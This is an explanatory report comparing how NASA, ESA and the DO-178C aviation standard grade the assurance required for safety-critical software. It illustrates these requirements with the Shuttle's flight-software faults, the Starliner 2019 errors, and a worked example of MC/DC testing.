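NASA's *Requirements Mapping Matrix*, an appendix to the directive, has a row for each requirement that a project may have to meet and a column for each class. An X marks the classes to which the requirement applies. Counting the marks gives these totals:

| Class | Requirements | What drops out compared with the class above |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | |
| B | 100 | Nothing, though one requirement is easier to meet |
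| C | 92 | Independent verification and validation (IV&V), a rating of the developer's methods, and three smaller items |
| D | 64 | A recorded architecture and design, peer reviews, retesting after changes, and tests on the real computer or a close simulation |
| E | 12 | Written requirements, tests, version control and the special rules for safety-critical code |
| F | 65 | (Not part of the sequence from A to E) |

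The totals are only a rough guide to effort. One requirement may take an afternoon of paperwork and another a year of testing, and some apply only if the project has safety-critical software or buys a component from someone else.

Classes A and B have the same 100 requirements, but one of them is stricter for Class A. It sets a minimum rating under Capability Maturity Model Integration (CMMI), a scheme for rating organisations that develop software. A certified appraiser examines how an organisation plans, tracks and checks its work, and gives it a maturity level from 1 to 5. At level 2, each project follows a managed plan. At level 3, projects also use processes shared across the organisation. NASA requires level 3 for Class A and level 2 for most of Class B. A separate directive on crewed spacecraft adds further testing and integration requirements for Class A.

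If the best supplier of a Class B product has no CMMI rating, NASA can still buy from it. An evaluator compares the supplier's practices with CMMI level 2, and the supplier and the project must correct any deficiencies. NASA also exempts Class B software on Class D payloads from the rating requirement (payload classes are separate from software classes). This exemption seems to be a leftover, because the directive's definitions put all software on those payloads in Class C.

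Whether a project needs IV&V depends on its size and importance as well as its software class. NASA requires it for Category 1 projects, the largest and most important, and for Category 2 projects with payloads in the two strictest grades. Class B software on a small science mission may therefore not need it. Officials can also select other projects for IV&V, but the directive is inconsistent about who may do so. The main text names the head of the mission directorate, while the matrix names NASA's chief of safety and mission assurance.

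Eight requirements no longer apply at Class C. Four concern IV&V, and a fifth is the CMMI rating. The other three are to run acceptance tests on data and code sent to the system after delivery, measure how often the software's requirements change, and assess the process that let a severe defect through. A Class C team must still record its design, have peers review its work, and test the software in conditions close to real use.

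At Class D, another 28 requirements no longer apply. The team must still write down its requirements, unit-test the code and test the finished software against the requirements. It doesn't have to record a design, and it only has to trace each requirement to the related hazards, tests and known defects. Teams in the higher classes must also trace each requirement to the design and to the broader requirement it came from, and trace the design to the code.

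As a result, the laser program's tests must reach 100% MC/DC, but the matrix does not require the team to peer-review the code or to rerun old tests after a change to check that nothing else broke. The safety standard also applies and may fill some of these gaps.

The 12 requirements for Class E software don't include testing. The team has to classify the software, check that it isn't safety-critical, assess its cybersecurity and keep a plan, among other administrative tasks. Class F has 65 requirements, including testing, but none of the five on safety-critical software. NASA acknowledges that a defect in Class F software may affect the safety of a system. Such software could turn out to be safety-critical and need a different class, but the matrix doesn't require a Class F project to check.

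In classes A to C, a team that builds an off-the-shelf component into its system must test it to the same level as a component written for that system. Tashakkor (2024), in *Verification and Validation of the OS for NASA*, discusses how the requirements apply to the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that NASA did not write.

### Tailoring

Tailoring is an approved and recorded change to the requirements a project must meet. NASA allows it for every requirement in the matrix, so an X means a project must comply or get permission not to. To request a change, the project gives its reasons and an evaluation of the risk. It can do this in the matrix, which then serves as both the request and the record of approval.

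The decision belongs to technical authorities, who are senior engineering, safety and medical officials outside the project's own management. They also check that the project has classified its software correctly and that any requirement it marked as not applicable really is irrelevant. Who has to approve depends on the requirement:

| Subject | Who must approve |
|---|---|
| Most requirements | The technical authorities at the project's NASA centre |
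| The developer's CMMI rating | The offices of the chief engineer and of safety and mission assurance at headquarters |
| Whether a project needs IV&V | NASA's chief of safety and mission assurance, who makes the final decision |
| Cybersecurity | An information security official, in addition to the usual authorities |
| Health and medicine | The office of the chief health and medical officer, in addition to the usual authorities |
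| Class F software | The chief information officer |

The project manager must formally accept the resulting risk. If the change affects human safety, the people who would bear the risk, or their official spokespeople and supervisors, must also agree. On a crewed mission, this gives the astronauts or their representatives a say in which checks the developers may skip.

The complexity limit is the easiest of the safety-critical rules to waive. A project manager can approve a function with a complexity above 15 after a review, whereas MC/DC coverage below 100% needs approval from the technical authorities. This flexibility makes some sense, because a long function that handles twenty simple commands may be clearer than the same code split into pieces, but it leaves the decision to someone who also has to meet a schedule.

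Tashakkor notes that NASA's centres, programmes and projects can also add requirements. They can agree on the same changes for a group of similar projects, so that each project doesn't have to justify them separately. The Langley Research Center has one form for classes A to C and separate forms for D and E. According to NASA's *Changes in NPR 7150.2D*, editing the spreadsheet version after someone has signed it invalidates the signature.

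### Classifying a crewed lander

Imagine that NASA is developing a lander to take two astronauts to the Moon. Four of the programs in the project might get these classes:

| Program | Class | Requirements | Safety-critical? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance code that steers the lander | A | 100 | Yes, because an error could cause a crash |
| Simulator for testing the guidance code in development | C | 92 | Probably not, unless it also controls dangerous equipment |
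| Analysis of soil data for a secondary science goal | D | 64 | No |
| Script that compares early ideas for the engine layout | E | 12 | No |

The simulator is two classes below the code it tests, because NASA excludes test systems used in development from Class A. A faulty simulator could hide a mistake in the guidance code, so teams that qualify flight software must use simulators validated and officially accepted for that purpose.

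The three programs in the lower classes could each move to a higher class without any change to their code. If flight controllers used the simulator during the mission to decide whether to abort the ascent, it would be Class A. If the soil data were part of the main mission data, the analysis program would be Class C. If the project used the script's results to choose the engine for the real lander, the script would no longer be Class E and would probably become Class D. In each case the project manager would have to update the plans and, if necessary, the suppliers' contracts. The need to reclassify a program is easy to miss, because the engineers who start using it for something new may not be the ones who classified it.

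### ESA's criticality categories

The European Space Agency (ESA) runs the European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS) with national space agencies and European industry, and uses its standards. *Space product assurance Software product assurance* (2025) defines four criticality categories, from A to D. *Space engineering Software* (2025) sets requirements that vary with the software's criticality. ECSS issued the current versions of both standards on 30 April 2025.

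European engineers first rate each spacecraft function from I to IV by how severe the consequences of its failure would be. The scale begins with catastrophic failures, according to Ansys, a maker of engineering software. The engineers then look for a compensating provision, which is hardware, other software or a human procedure that could make up for the failure.

| Severity of the function's failure | Software category without a compensating provision | Software category with one |
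|---|---|---|
| I | A | B |
| II | B | C |
| III | C | D |
| IV | D | D |

Suppose a guidance failure on the Moon lander would kill the crew. Guidance is then a severity category I function. If nothing can compensate for a failure, the guidance software is Category A. If the crew could land safely by following a manual procedure, it would be Category B. If a second program could take over, the main program would be Category B and the backup Category A, because software that serves as the compensating provision gets the category in the middle column. Adding a third program would not lower the main program's category any further. Under NASA's scheme, all of these guidance programs would be Class A.

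ECSS has its own matrix of requirements, with about 250 clauses apart from those on security. All of them apply to categories A and B. Category C drops three completely, including the one on independent verification by a third party. Category D drops about 40 and weakens others. For instance, a Category D team doesn't have to do formal unit testing, and its design standards are only recommended. The clauses differ too much from NASA's requirements to compare the totals directly, but ECSS has no reduction nearly as steep as NASA's, from 64 requirements in Class D to 12 in Class E.

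For categories A and B, ECSS requires third-party verification where the project's risks justify the cost. The customer can also accept an independent team within the developer's organisation, which would not meet NASA's definition of IV&V. The 2025 version adds that outside verification may not replace any of the checks the supplier must do itself.

ECSS also gives the supplier more choice in handling critical software. In categories A to C, the supplier has to choose measures, justify them and show that it has applied them. ECSS suggests measures such as inspecting all the source code, using a safer subset of a programming language, and testing every branch. The supplier can match the measures to the software, but the customer needs enough expertise to recognise a weak selection. NASA's fixed limits on coverage and complexity are easier to check, though they may require a lot of work on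 code where another method would find more faults.

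## How flight software for crewed missions is built and checked

NASA's Class A software includes the flight software for the Space Shuttle, Orion, and the company-built capsules that take crews to the International Space Station. The Shuttle carried astronauts from 1981 to 2011. Engineers and outside reviewers have published an unusually full record of its software, including faults that went unnoticed through years of flights.

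### The Shuttle's five computers

The Shuttle needed constant control during ascent and descent. SLDinfo's *Two Aerospace Eras Cross* quotes a contractor's manager as saying that in some conditions, 120 milliseconds without control could mean losing the vehicle.

Four of the Shuttle's five onboard computers ran identical copies of the primary software, which IBM wrote in Houston. The four compared their inputs and outputs every 3 to 4 milliseconds, and the operating system could drop a failed computer at once, according to *Statistical Software Engineering* (1996), a study by the National Research Council, which advises the US government. NASA wanted the Shuttle to keep working normally after one failure and to get home safely after a second. In *The "Bug" Heard 'Round the World* (1981), Garman, who was deputy chief of NASA's spacecraft software division, explains that a vote takes three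 computers, so the Shuttle needed four to have three left after the first failure.

Voting doesn't help against a systematic fault, so in 1976 NASA decided to load different software into the fifth computer. Rockwell wrote this backup software with its own operating system. The backup had about 90,000 lines of code, compared with 400,000 in the primary software, and did only what was needed to finish a launch or landing safely and keep control in orbit. The backup and primary teams still worked from the same requirements and used the same programming language, compiler and model of computer, so a mistake in any of these could have affected both programs.

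The backup read the sensor data that the primary computers fetched. If the data didn't arrive as expected, the backup stopped reading it, so that a fault in the primary computers could not corrupt the backup too. The astronauts had to switch to the backup by hand and could not switch back. They had to decide quickly because the backup's data soon went stale. Garman wrote that engineers still argued over whether the extra complexity had cancelled out the gain in reliability. As of the National Research Council's 1996 report, no crew had used the backup in flight.

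### The fault that delayed the first launch

On 10 April 1981, about 20 minutes before the first Shuttle was due to lift off, technicians turned on the backup computer and it could not synchronise with the primary computers. They suspected the backup, but the fault was in the primary software, which had been running without apparent trouble for almost 30 hours.

The primary software ran hundreds of repeating tasks every second. When technicians turned on the first computer, it calculated a start time slightly in the future for these tasks, to keep them in step with the vehicle's telemetry. The calculation needed the current time, but four computers reading their own clocks would get slightly different times. The software therefore normally used the top entry in its queue of upcoming tasks, which was identical in all four. The first computer to start was supposed to have an empty queue, in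 which case it used its clock.

About two years before the flight, programmers had added a shared routine that ran before this calculation and put an entry in the queue. The entry's time was so close to the current time that it did no harm. A year later, they slightly lengthened a delay in the routine to fix an unrelated overload. The entry's time was then far enough ahead that, in one start out of 67, the calculated start time appeared to have passed. The operating system then moved the start back by one cycle.

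Nearly everything ran one cycle late as a result. The few tasks that did not depend on the calculation ran on time, including the one that fetched commands radioed from the ground. Those fetches appeared a cycle early to the backup, so it stopped reading the data lines they used.

NASA restarted the computers on Friday night, which cleared the fault, and launched on Sunday. The engineers did not know the cause, but they knew that if the timing was correct at the start, it would stay correct for the whole flight. An IBM analyst worked out the cause about eight hours after the launch.

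Most simulations had not started the computers from scratch, because doing so was expensive. To reveal the fault, a test that did start them from scratch also needed either the backup or an accurate model of the telemetry, and even then it would pass 66 times out of 67. Garman believed that one laboratory had run into the fault about four months before the flight. Rerunning the old tests after each change, as NASA now requires for Class A, would probably not have exposed it.

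### How the contractors worked

NASA first expected the Shuttle's software to cost $20 million but spent about $200 million, according to its own history, *Computers in Spaceflight*. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993) put the cost of maintaining and upgrading it at well over $100 million a year. Of this, the development contractors received about $60 million and one test laboratory another $24 million. About 275 people supported the development work.

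NASA received a new release of the flight software about once a year, and each took up to 28 months to develop. Zelkowitz and Rus (2004) give an average of 18,000 new or changed lines per release, in a program of 450,000 lines. At $100 million a year, each new or changed line cost more than $5,000. The contractors also maintained 1.4 million lines of code for building, testing and simulating the flight software, and held that code to the same standard of quality.

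IBM had separate groups to check the requirements, write the code, test it and assemble the release. Its engineers inspected designs and code by reading them, before any test. When they found a fault, they took four steps:

1. They removed it.
2. They identified its root cause.
3. They corrected the part of the process that should have caught it earlier.
4. They searched the rest of the software for similar faults.

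They also recorded how severe each fault was, how long it had existed, and why nobody had found it sooner. IBM reported finding about 80% of errors before it assembled a release and 98% before it delivered one. NASA then tested the software with flight hardware and trained crews on it for six to nine months. United Space Alliance (2001), the contractor that later took over the work, reported fewer than 0.1 defects per thousand changed lines over five years, which would be fewer than two in an average release.

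For the first seven years of flights, IBM did most of the checking of its own software. In 1988, after two reviews had criticised this, NASA hired Intermetrics to provide independent verification and validation (IV&V) with a staff of 40. NASA later cut the staff to 24 and planned to end the work by October 1992 to save $3.2 million a year, roughly 3% of the software budget. The Shuttle programme office argued that the development process was mature enough to do without IV&V.

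A committee of the National Research Council disagreed and called the process inadequate without independent verification and validation (IV&V). IBM, Rockwell and one of NASA's centres objected that the evidence did not support this conclusion for their parts of the work. The committee replied that it had judged the process as a whole. NASA kept the verifier, but the programme office still controlled the verifier's budget and what it could investigate, so the verifier was less independent than NASA's current definition of IV&V requires.

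### Faults that flew undetected

Between 1981 and 1993, engineers found 16 errors in released versions of the Shuttle's primary software that could have destroyed the vehicle or killed its crew. According to the National Research Council, eight of them were in code that flew, but none took effect in flight. Twelve less severe errors did appear in flight, and three of those threatened the mission. NASA also flew with known faults. One flight in 1992 flew with 50 discrepancies that NASA had waived. Three of them could have been fatal, but only in circumstances that procedures or the design were supposed to rule out.

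Orr (2015), in *Space Shuttle Flight Software Potential Loss of Crew Errors*, goes through the fatal errors one by one. Orr, who had worked on the software, counts 17 and considers that crews were exposed to six. He also describes one that was on board during a launch attempt that stopped on the pad. Five examples show how narrow the conditions usually were:

| Possible result | Trigger | How engineers found it |
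|---|---|---|
| All four primary computers lock up | A third engine fails between 0.91 and 1.42 seconds after the second | A crew ran into it in a simulator in 1981, after the first flight |
| The boosters fail to separate | Two parts of the program run in the same cycle and delay a command | IBM raised a concern in 1984, and a hardware test confirmed it |
| Steering thrusters fire without fuel and stop working | A second engine fails within 1.5 seconds of a change of fuel supply | Developers reviewed the code for another change in 1986 |
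| The program overwrites vital parts of its own memory | An astronaut types a number that doesn't exist | Developers found it in 1986 |
| The Shuttle follows a dangerous path after losing an engine | The engine fails within 40 milliseconds of booster ignition | Another contractor read through the code in 1988 |

The booster fault came closest to affecting a flight. On 26 June 1984, an automatic abort stopped Discovery's launch six seconds before lift-off, after the engines had started. Nobody yet knew of the fault, and Orr puts the chance that it would have been triggered at one in six. If it had been, the crew would have had four seconds to switch to the backup. The hardware test revealed the fault two months later, hours before the next launch attempt, and NASA postponed the launch to correct the software.

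Most of these errors required an unusual combination of failures. The National Research Council found that the contractors' inspections paid little attention to such cases. It quoted an earlier study by Herbert Hecht, who estimated that handling rare conditions better could prevent more than half of all software failures and over two-thirds of the most severe ones. The independent verifier also found four potentially fatal errors in how the primary and backup programs worked together, including one that could have shut down all the main engines.

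Testers had exercised every decision both ways in the code that mishandled the astronaut's mistyped number. They missed the fault because it damaged memory outside the part of the program whose results they recorded. Complete structural coverage shows that the tests ran all the code, but testers can still miss a fault if they don't check the memory it damages.

Another error stayed in the software partly because NASA graded functions by their importance to safety. In May 1992 the crew of Endeavour had to catch a stranded Intelsat communications satellite, and the program that calculated the approach failed to reach an answer because it mixed numbers of different precision. NASA had already ordered a search for such mixtures, and Intermetrics had found more than 3,400. To save money, NASA then limited the detailed analysis to safety-critical functions, which did not include this calculation.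 The program passed every preflight test because it met its requirements, which specified the wrong precision. The Council recommended that the verifier also examine some non-critical functions.

According to Orr, NASA later estimated that the first Shuttle flight had about a 1 in 12 chance of losing the crew and vehicle, and a 1 in 600 chance of losing them to a software error during launch. By the Shuttle's last year, these risks had fallen to 1 in 90 and 1 in 4,400. Software errors during launch therefore made up about 2% of the total risk both times. The estimates come from a model, because the Shuttle flew only 135 times and its software never caused a fatal accident.

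### Orion

Orion has four flight control modules, each with two processors that run the same software and compare their results. If the results differ, the module stops sending commands and the other modules continue. This protects the crew against radiation that changes a value in one processor, but not against a systematic fault. Prokop's *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance* sorts 55 incidents from 1962 to 2023 partly by whether the software gave a wrong output or none at all. This matters to designers because a backup can take over far more easily from a computer that produces no output than from one that keeps sending plausible but wrong commands.

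Orion's backup flight software is a simpler, separately written program. Unlike the Shuttle's backup, it runs on a different type of computer from the primary software, so the two programs share fewer possible sources of error.

Orion's software also has to make up for weaknesses in the hardware. During the uncrewed Artemis I flight in 2022, power switches opened without a command 24 times, and engineers blamed radiation. NASA's inspector general reported in 2024 that NASA had changed the software and added new procedures for the first crewed flight, but had not permanently fixed the hardware. The inspector general warned that the spacecraft could lose some of its redundancy or power in further incidents.

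Artemis II took four astronauts around the Moon in April 2026 and brought them home safely. Seven weeks later, NASA held a public event on the lessons from Orion (NASA, 2026). Dobrijevic (2026) reports that the astronaut Victor Glover recalled an alert about a possible cabin leak that came 15 minutes before a crucial engine burn. Glover said the same alert five minutes later could have changed everything. Engineers who design a leak alarm have to guard against missed leaks, which could kill the crew, as well as false alarms, which could end the mission.

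Published accounts of the flight contain much less information about software errors than the Shuttle's reviewers gave. Even a perfect flight of about ten days would be weak evidence about rare faults, for the reasons Littlewood and Strigini gave.

### The Power of Ten

In 2006 Gerard Holzmann of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) published *The Power of 10*, a set of ten rules for writing safety-critical code in the programming language C. JPL builds robotic spacecraft such as the Mars rovers, and the rules come from that work. NASA does not require them for crewed spacecraft. Holzmann thought that most coding standards had too many rules, often more than a hundred, and that programmers largely ignored them. He wanted a list short enough to remember and strict enough for a program to check automatically. Four of the rules show the reasoning:

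- A function may not call itself, directly or through other functions. A checking tool can then work out the most memory that a chain of calls will ever need.
- Every loop must have a fixed upper limit on its repetitions, so that a tool can prove that it ends.
- The program may not request more memory after it has started up. Such requests take an unpredictable time and can fail, and programmers often forget to release memory or use it after releasing it.
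- A function should fit on one printed page, or about 60 lines, so that a reader can understand and check it as a unit.

Another rule requires an average of at least two assertions per function. An assertion checks a condition that should always be true, such as that a speed is not negative, and starts a recovery action if the condition is false.

Rules like these might have caught some of the Shuttle's faults. The code that mishandled the mistyped number lacked a pair of statements, and Orr thinks reviewers missed the gap because the surrounding block was two and a half pages long. The primary computers locked up because the program used an invalid number to choose which code to run next, and an assertion could have prevented the lockup. Neither rule would have helped with the timing fault of 1981, because each function was reasonable by itself and the error lay in how they interacted.

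### Boeing Starliner in December 2019

Boeing built the Starliner capsule under a NASA contract to carry astronauts to the space station. On 20 December 2019, Boeing launched one without a crew for a test flight of about a week. The capsule was supposed to set its mission clock from the Atlas V rocket after the final countdown had begun. The software left out that condition and read the rocket's clock too early, which made the capsule's clock wrong by about 11 hours.

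When the capsule separated from the rocket, its software therefore acted as if the mission had reached a later stage. It skipped the burn that should have put the capsule into orbit, and used up fuel by firing small thrusters to hold a precise position. Radio trouble delayed the controllers' commands to correct this. They eventually got the capsule into a stable orbit, but it had too little fuel left to reach the station.

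Boeing then searched the rest of the software for errors while the capsule was still in orbit. It found one in the sequence for disposing of the service module, the part of the spacecraft that drops away before re-entry. The software matched commands to the wrong thrusters. After separation, the service module could have fired the wrong thrusters and hit the capsule, perhaps damaging its heat shield. Engineers sent up a correction a few hours before the capsule landed safely on 22 December.

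More complete tests could have revealed both errors. Boeing had divided the mission into segments and tested them separately, because a full run from launch to docking would have taken more than 25 hours. Its joint test with the rocket's software ended at separation, just before the timing error would have become visible. For the service module test, the real thruster controller was needed elsewhere, so Boeing used an emulator, a program that imitates the controller. The emulator also had the wrong map, so the software appeared to work.

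Tests with 100% structural coverage of Starliner's clock routine could still have missed the error, because the programmers had left out a condition. Even modified condition/decision coverage, the strictest measure NASA requires, covers only conditions that are in the code. Comparing the code with the requirement, or running the mission for long enough in testing, would have been much more likely to expose the error.

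NASA said in February 2020 that Boeing had had many opportunities to catch the errors during its quality checks, and admitted that NASA's own oversight had been insufficient. Steve Stich, who managed the commercial crew programme, later said that NASA had paid closer attention to its other supplier, SpaceX, whose approach to developing software was less traditional. NASA knew Boeing's methods from decades of working together, and had probably placed too few people in Boeing's software process.

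By July 2020 a joint NASA and Boeing review had made 80 recommendations:

| Subject | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and simulation | 21 | Run the whole mission before each flight, with as much real hardware as possible |
| Requirements | 10 | Check that tests cover every requirement with several logical conditions |
| Process and operations | 35 | Bring more specialists into peer reviews and reviews of test data |
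| Software | 7 | Correct the two errors and the way the capsule selects an antenna |
| Knowledge and hardware | 7 | Change the approach to IV&V and add a radio filter |

Only seven of the 80 recommendations from the review of Starliner's first uncrewed test flight, in 2019, were mainly about the code. NASA treats flight software for crewed missions as Class A, but that classification did not ensure that anyone tested the parts together. Boeing repeated the uncrewed test in May 2022, and that capsule reached the International Space Station. Two astronauts flew on the next mission in June 2024. Their capsule had thruster failures and helium leaks, which were mainly hardware problems, and NASA brought it back without the crew.

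### Who sets the requirements for private crews

NASA sets the requirements for its own spacecraft through its directives. When its astronauts fly on a company's capsule, NASA sets the requirements in the contract and certifies the capsule before regular flights begin. It also has safety rules for any vehicle that visits the space station. On a private flight that doesn't visit the station, the company largely decides how much assurance the software needs to protect the people on board.

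The FAA licenses these flights, but its authority is mainly over risks to the public. In 2004 Congress barred it for eight years from regulating the safety of people on board, to let the young industry gain experience before anyone wrote detailed rules. Congress has extended the ban repeatedly, and under the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2024 it ends on 1 January 2028. To protect people on board, the FAA can usually restrict a design or practice only after it has killed or seriously injured someone on a licensed flight, or has contributed to an event with a high risk of doing so.

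Two existing rules give passengers some protection. The company must warn them in writing of the known risks and tell them that the US government has not certified the vehicle as safe for them. Before it carries a passenger, it must also verify that the hardware and software work together in real flight conditions, and this verification must include at least one test flight. The second rule would have required something like Starliner's test, but it does not specify an assurance level or how much of the code the tests must cover. The FAA also publishes recommended practices for protecting occupants, but companies do not have to follow them.

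Supporters of the ban argue that the vehicles differ too much, and have flown too seldom, for good rules to be possible. But written consent is a weak substitute for rules, because passengers have no practical way to judge how well a company has tested its abort software. Passengers on SpaceX's Dragon benefit from the work NASA required for its own crews, but only while the capsule stays the same. For the private Polaris Dawn mission in September 2024, SpaceX modified a Dragon so that its crew could open the hatch for a spacewalk, and NASA's certification did not cover the changes.

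## What aviation requires at each software level

Developers of airliner software normally follow the DO-178C standard. RTCA, a US standards body, and its European counterpart EUROCAE published it in December 2011 as an update of the 1992 edition, DO-178B. Before developers apply it, safety engineers assign the software a DAL, which DO-178C calls its software level. The level determines which objectives, or required results, the team has to satisfy. For example, one objective is that the source code complies with the requirements it came from.

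The team can largely choose its own methods. DO-178C describes activities for satisfying each objective, but a team may plan different ones if the regulator approves. To show that code complies with its requirements, one company might have engineers read it line by line, while another uses an analysis tool. According to Quéré and Baufreton, the standards for cars, railways, nuclear plants and industrial automation mostly specify methods instead. EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, accepts DO-178C as one way to comply with its rules. In *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, EASA tells applicants who use the standard to satisfy every objective for the software's level.

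### How many objectives apply

DO-178C sets 71 objectives for Level A software, 69 for Level B, 62 for Level C, 26 for Level D and none for Level E. These totals come from *DO-178C Guidance* by Rapita Systems, a company that sells testing tools, and they match the objectives listed for each level in *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study for the FAA.

| Subject | Level D | Level C | Level B | Level A |
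|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 2 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Producing the requirements, design and code | 4 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Checking the requirements, design and code | 5 | 23 | 29 | 29 |
| Testing the finished program | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Checking that the tests are good enough | 1 | 6 | 7 | 9 |
| Controlling versions and changes | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Quality assurance | 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Working with the regulator | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
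| **Total** | **26** | **62** | **69** | **71** |
| Objectives that require independence | 2 | 5 | 18 | 30 |

An independent checker under DO-178C can work for the same company as the developer, so the rule is weaker than NASA's definition of IV&V. The bottom row shows the usual figures, which fit Holloway and Graydon's lists. Rapita Systems' figures are three higher at every level. By either count, 13 more objectives require independence at Level B than at Level C, and another 12 do at Level A.

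Level B has only seven more objectives than Level C, yet Quéré and Baufreton rank it as far more work, probably partly because of the independent checking. The level also affects how strictly a team must control its documents. For instance, levels B and C have the same planning objectives, but a Level B team must keep its plans under tighter control.

### What each level adds

To illustrate the steps, suppose an airliner's designers require the program that controls its cabin air valve to close the valve if the cabin loses pressure in flight.

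At Level D, the team turns this into high-level requirements, such as closing the valve within one second of the pressure falling below a limit. It checks that they are accurate and consistent, and that each can be traced to what the aircraft's designers asked for. It then tests the finished program against them with both normal and abnormal inputs, but nobody has to review the source code.

Level C adds 36 objectives, more than any other step, and most of them concern the program's internals. The team writes low-level requirements detailed enough to turn directly into code, such as a requirement that the program average the last four pressure readings and compare the result with a stored limit. Reviewers check these requirements against the high-level ones, and check the code against both the low-level requirements and the design. The team must also follow written standards for requirements,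 design and code. Its tests must cover the low-level requirements and run every statement in the program at least once, which is called statement coverage. They must also exercise the ways the program's components pass data to and trigger each other.

Level B adds decision coverage, which requires tests to make every decision in the code come out both true and false. Three more objectives concern whether the requirements and design suit the computer that will run the program, for example whether its processor is fast enough. The remaining three concern whether the low-level requirements, design and code are verifiable. An independent person must now confirm, among other things, that the algorithms are accurate and that the source code complies with the low-level requirements.

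Level A adds only two objectives. One is MC/DC, which NASA also requires for safety-critical code. The other is to find any compiled code that can't be traced to the source code and verify it separately. The compiler, which translates source code into instructions for the processor, can add instructions that don't correspond to anything the programmer wrote, such as a check that halts the program if it tries to read the eleventh item in a list of ten. Tests that run every statement in the source code may miss many of these instructions. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) cites an estimate that such tests might reach 75% or less of the compiled program.

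### What DO-178C assumes

Holloway and Graydon rewrote DO-178C as an explicit argument, with a diagram showing what evidence supports each conclusion. They found that nearly all of it is about correctness, meaning that the program does what its requirements specify. Correct software is safe only if the requirements include everything needed for safety, and DO-178C leaves that to a separate safety process. If a requirement is dangerous, a team that follows the standard well will still implement it correctly. For example, the MCAS software on the Boeing 737 MAX worked as specified, but the specified behavior was dangerous.

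DO-178C provides one link back to the safety engineers by requiring developers to report any requirements they add themselves, which it calls derived requirements. Developers often have to add these. For example, the valve team might decide that the program should ignore the pressure sensor for two seconds after a restart, while the readings settle. The team must report this because a safety engineer may know that two seconds is too long.

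Holloway and Graydon also found that DO-178C seldom explains why a set of objectives is sufficient. The committee that wrote it broadly agreed that nearly all the objectives were needed, but not on why, and it agreed even less on why they were assigned to particular levels. The boundaries between the levels therefore rest on the committee's judgement, not on a calculation. Holloway and Graydon suspect that the missing reasons help explain why some assessors demand more than others.

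### How MC/DC works

A condition is a true-or-false expression, such as "the cabin pressure is too low", that can't be split into simpler ones. A decision is a single condition, or several joined by words such as "and" and "or". To achieve MC/DC, tests must make every condition and every decision true at least once and false at least once. They must also show that each condition can change the outcome of its decision while the other conditions stay the same.

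Suppose the program closes the cabin valve when "A and (B or C)" is true, where:

- A means that the aircraft is in flight
- B means that the cabin pressure is too low
- C means that the pilots have turned on a switch to close the valve

Three conditions can combine in eight ways:

| Test | A: in flight | B: pressure too low | C: switch on | Close the valve? | Chosen for MC/DC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
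| 1 | True | True | True | Yes | |
| 2 | True | True | False | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | True | False | True | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | True | False | False | No | Yes |
| 5 | False | True | True | No | |
| 6 | False | True | False | No | Yes |
| 7 | False | False | True | No | |
| 8 | False | False | False | No | |

Four tests are enough, because they contain a pair for each condition in which only that condition changes and the outcome changes with it:

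| Condition | Pair of tests | What the pair shows |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 and 6 | When the pressure is low and the switch is off, the valve closes in flight but not on the ground |
| B | 2 and 4 | In flight with the switch off, the valve closes only if the pressure is low |
| C | 3 and 4 | In flight with normal pressure, the valve closes only if the switch is on |

The weaker measures need fewer tests but miss more mistakes. Test 1 alone gives statement coverage, because it runs the command that closes the valve. Adding test 8 gives decision coverage. A program that checked only the cabin pressure would pass both tests but fail test 3, because it would leave the valve open when the pilots wanted it closed.

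MC/DC needs at least n + 1 tests for a decision with n independent conditions, while testing every combination takes 2ⁿ. With three conditions, that is four tests instead of eight. With 36 conditions, it is 37 tests instead of about 69 billion, which would take almost 22 years to run at 100 tests a second. Hayhurst and colleagues report a count of 20,256 logical expressions in Level A software from five airborne systems. About 81% had a single condition, for which MC/DC requires no more than decision coverage, and only two had 36 or more.

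### What MC/DC can miss

The four chosen tests leave four of the eight combinations untried. Each untried combination could give either answer, so 2⁴ = 16 different truth tables would pass, and only one of them is right. Suppose the programmer misplaces the brackets and writes "(A and B) or C". This program passes all four tests, and the tests even achieve full MC/DC on the faulty code, but it would close the valve on the ground whenever the switch was on. Replacing test 6 with test 7 would expose this mistake but miss another, "(A and C) or B".

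The way a programmer writes a decision also affects which tests MC/DC requires. The valve program could first store the result of "B or C" as "needed" and then check "A and needed". Tests 2, 4, 6 and 7 would then achieve MC/DC on both lines. Of these, only test 7 has the switch on, and in that test the aircraft is on the ground, where the valve stays open anyway. The team could therefore report 100% coverage without showing that the pilots can close the valve in flight.

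The most serious limitation is that MC/DC can't reveal a missing requirement, just as it could have missed the condition left out of Starliner's clock routine. If nobody wrote down that the valve should stay open while the crew clears smoke from the cabin, tests can reach full coverage without checking that it does. MC/DC also treats "the pressure is too low" as either true or false, so tests can reach full coverage even if the programmer typed the wrong pressure limit.

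### What a gap in coverage means

Under DO-178C, testers write tests from the requirements, run them, and only then measure what percentage of the code the tests exercised. Testers who wrote tests from the code to raise that percentage would not notice a requirement the programmer forgot. They would also be tempted to accept whatever the program did as correct.

A gap in coverage is therefore a reason to investigate, as it is at NASA. Depending on the cause, the team writes the missing test, adds the missing requirement and tests the code against it, or removes code that serves no purpose.

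In *An Empirical Evaluation of the MCDC Coverage Criterion on the HETE-2 Satellite*, Dupuy and Leveson (2000) applied MC/DC to the attitude control software of HETE-2, a small scientific satellite that MIT was building for NASA to study gamma-ray bursts. They found missing tests, missing requirements and useless code. The software, about 6,000 lines of C, kept the satellite pointing in the right direction, and a failure could have ended the mission. It had ten modes, with complicated rules for switching between them.

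Dupuy and Leveson wanted to know whether MC/DC would find errors that ordinary testing had missed, because some people in the aviation industry considered it expensive and ineffective. They first wrote tests from the specification and ran them with a simulator of the satellite and its surroundings. These tests found several errors, including a threshold that was 1,000 times too high. They then used coverage tools to find code that the tests had not fully exercised, and wrote more tests to cover it.

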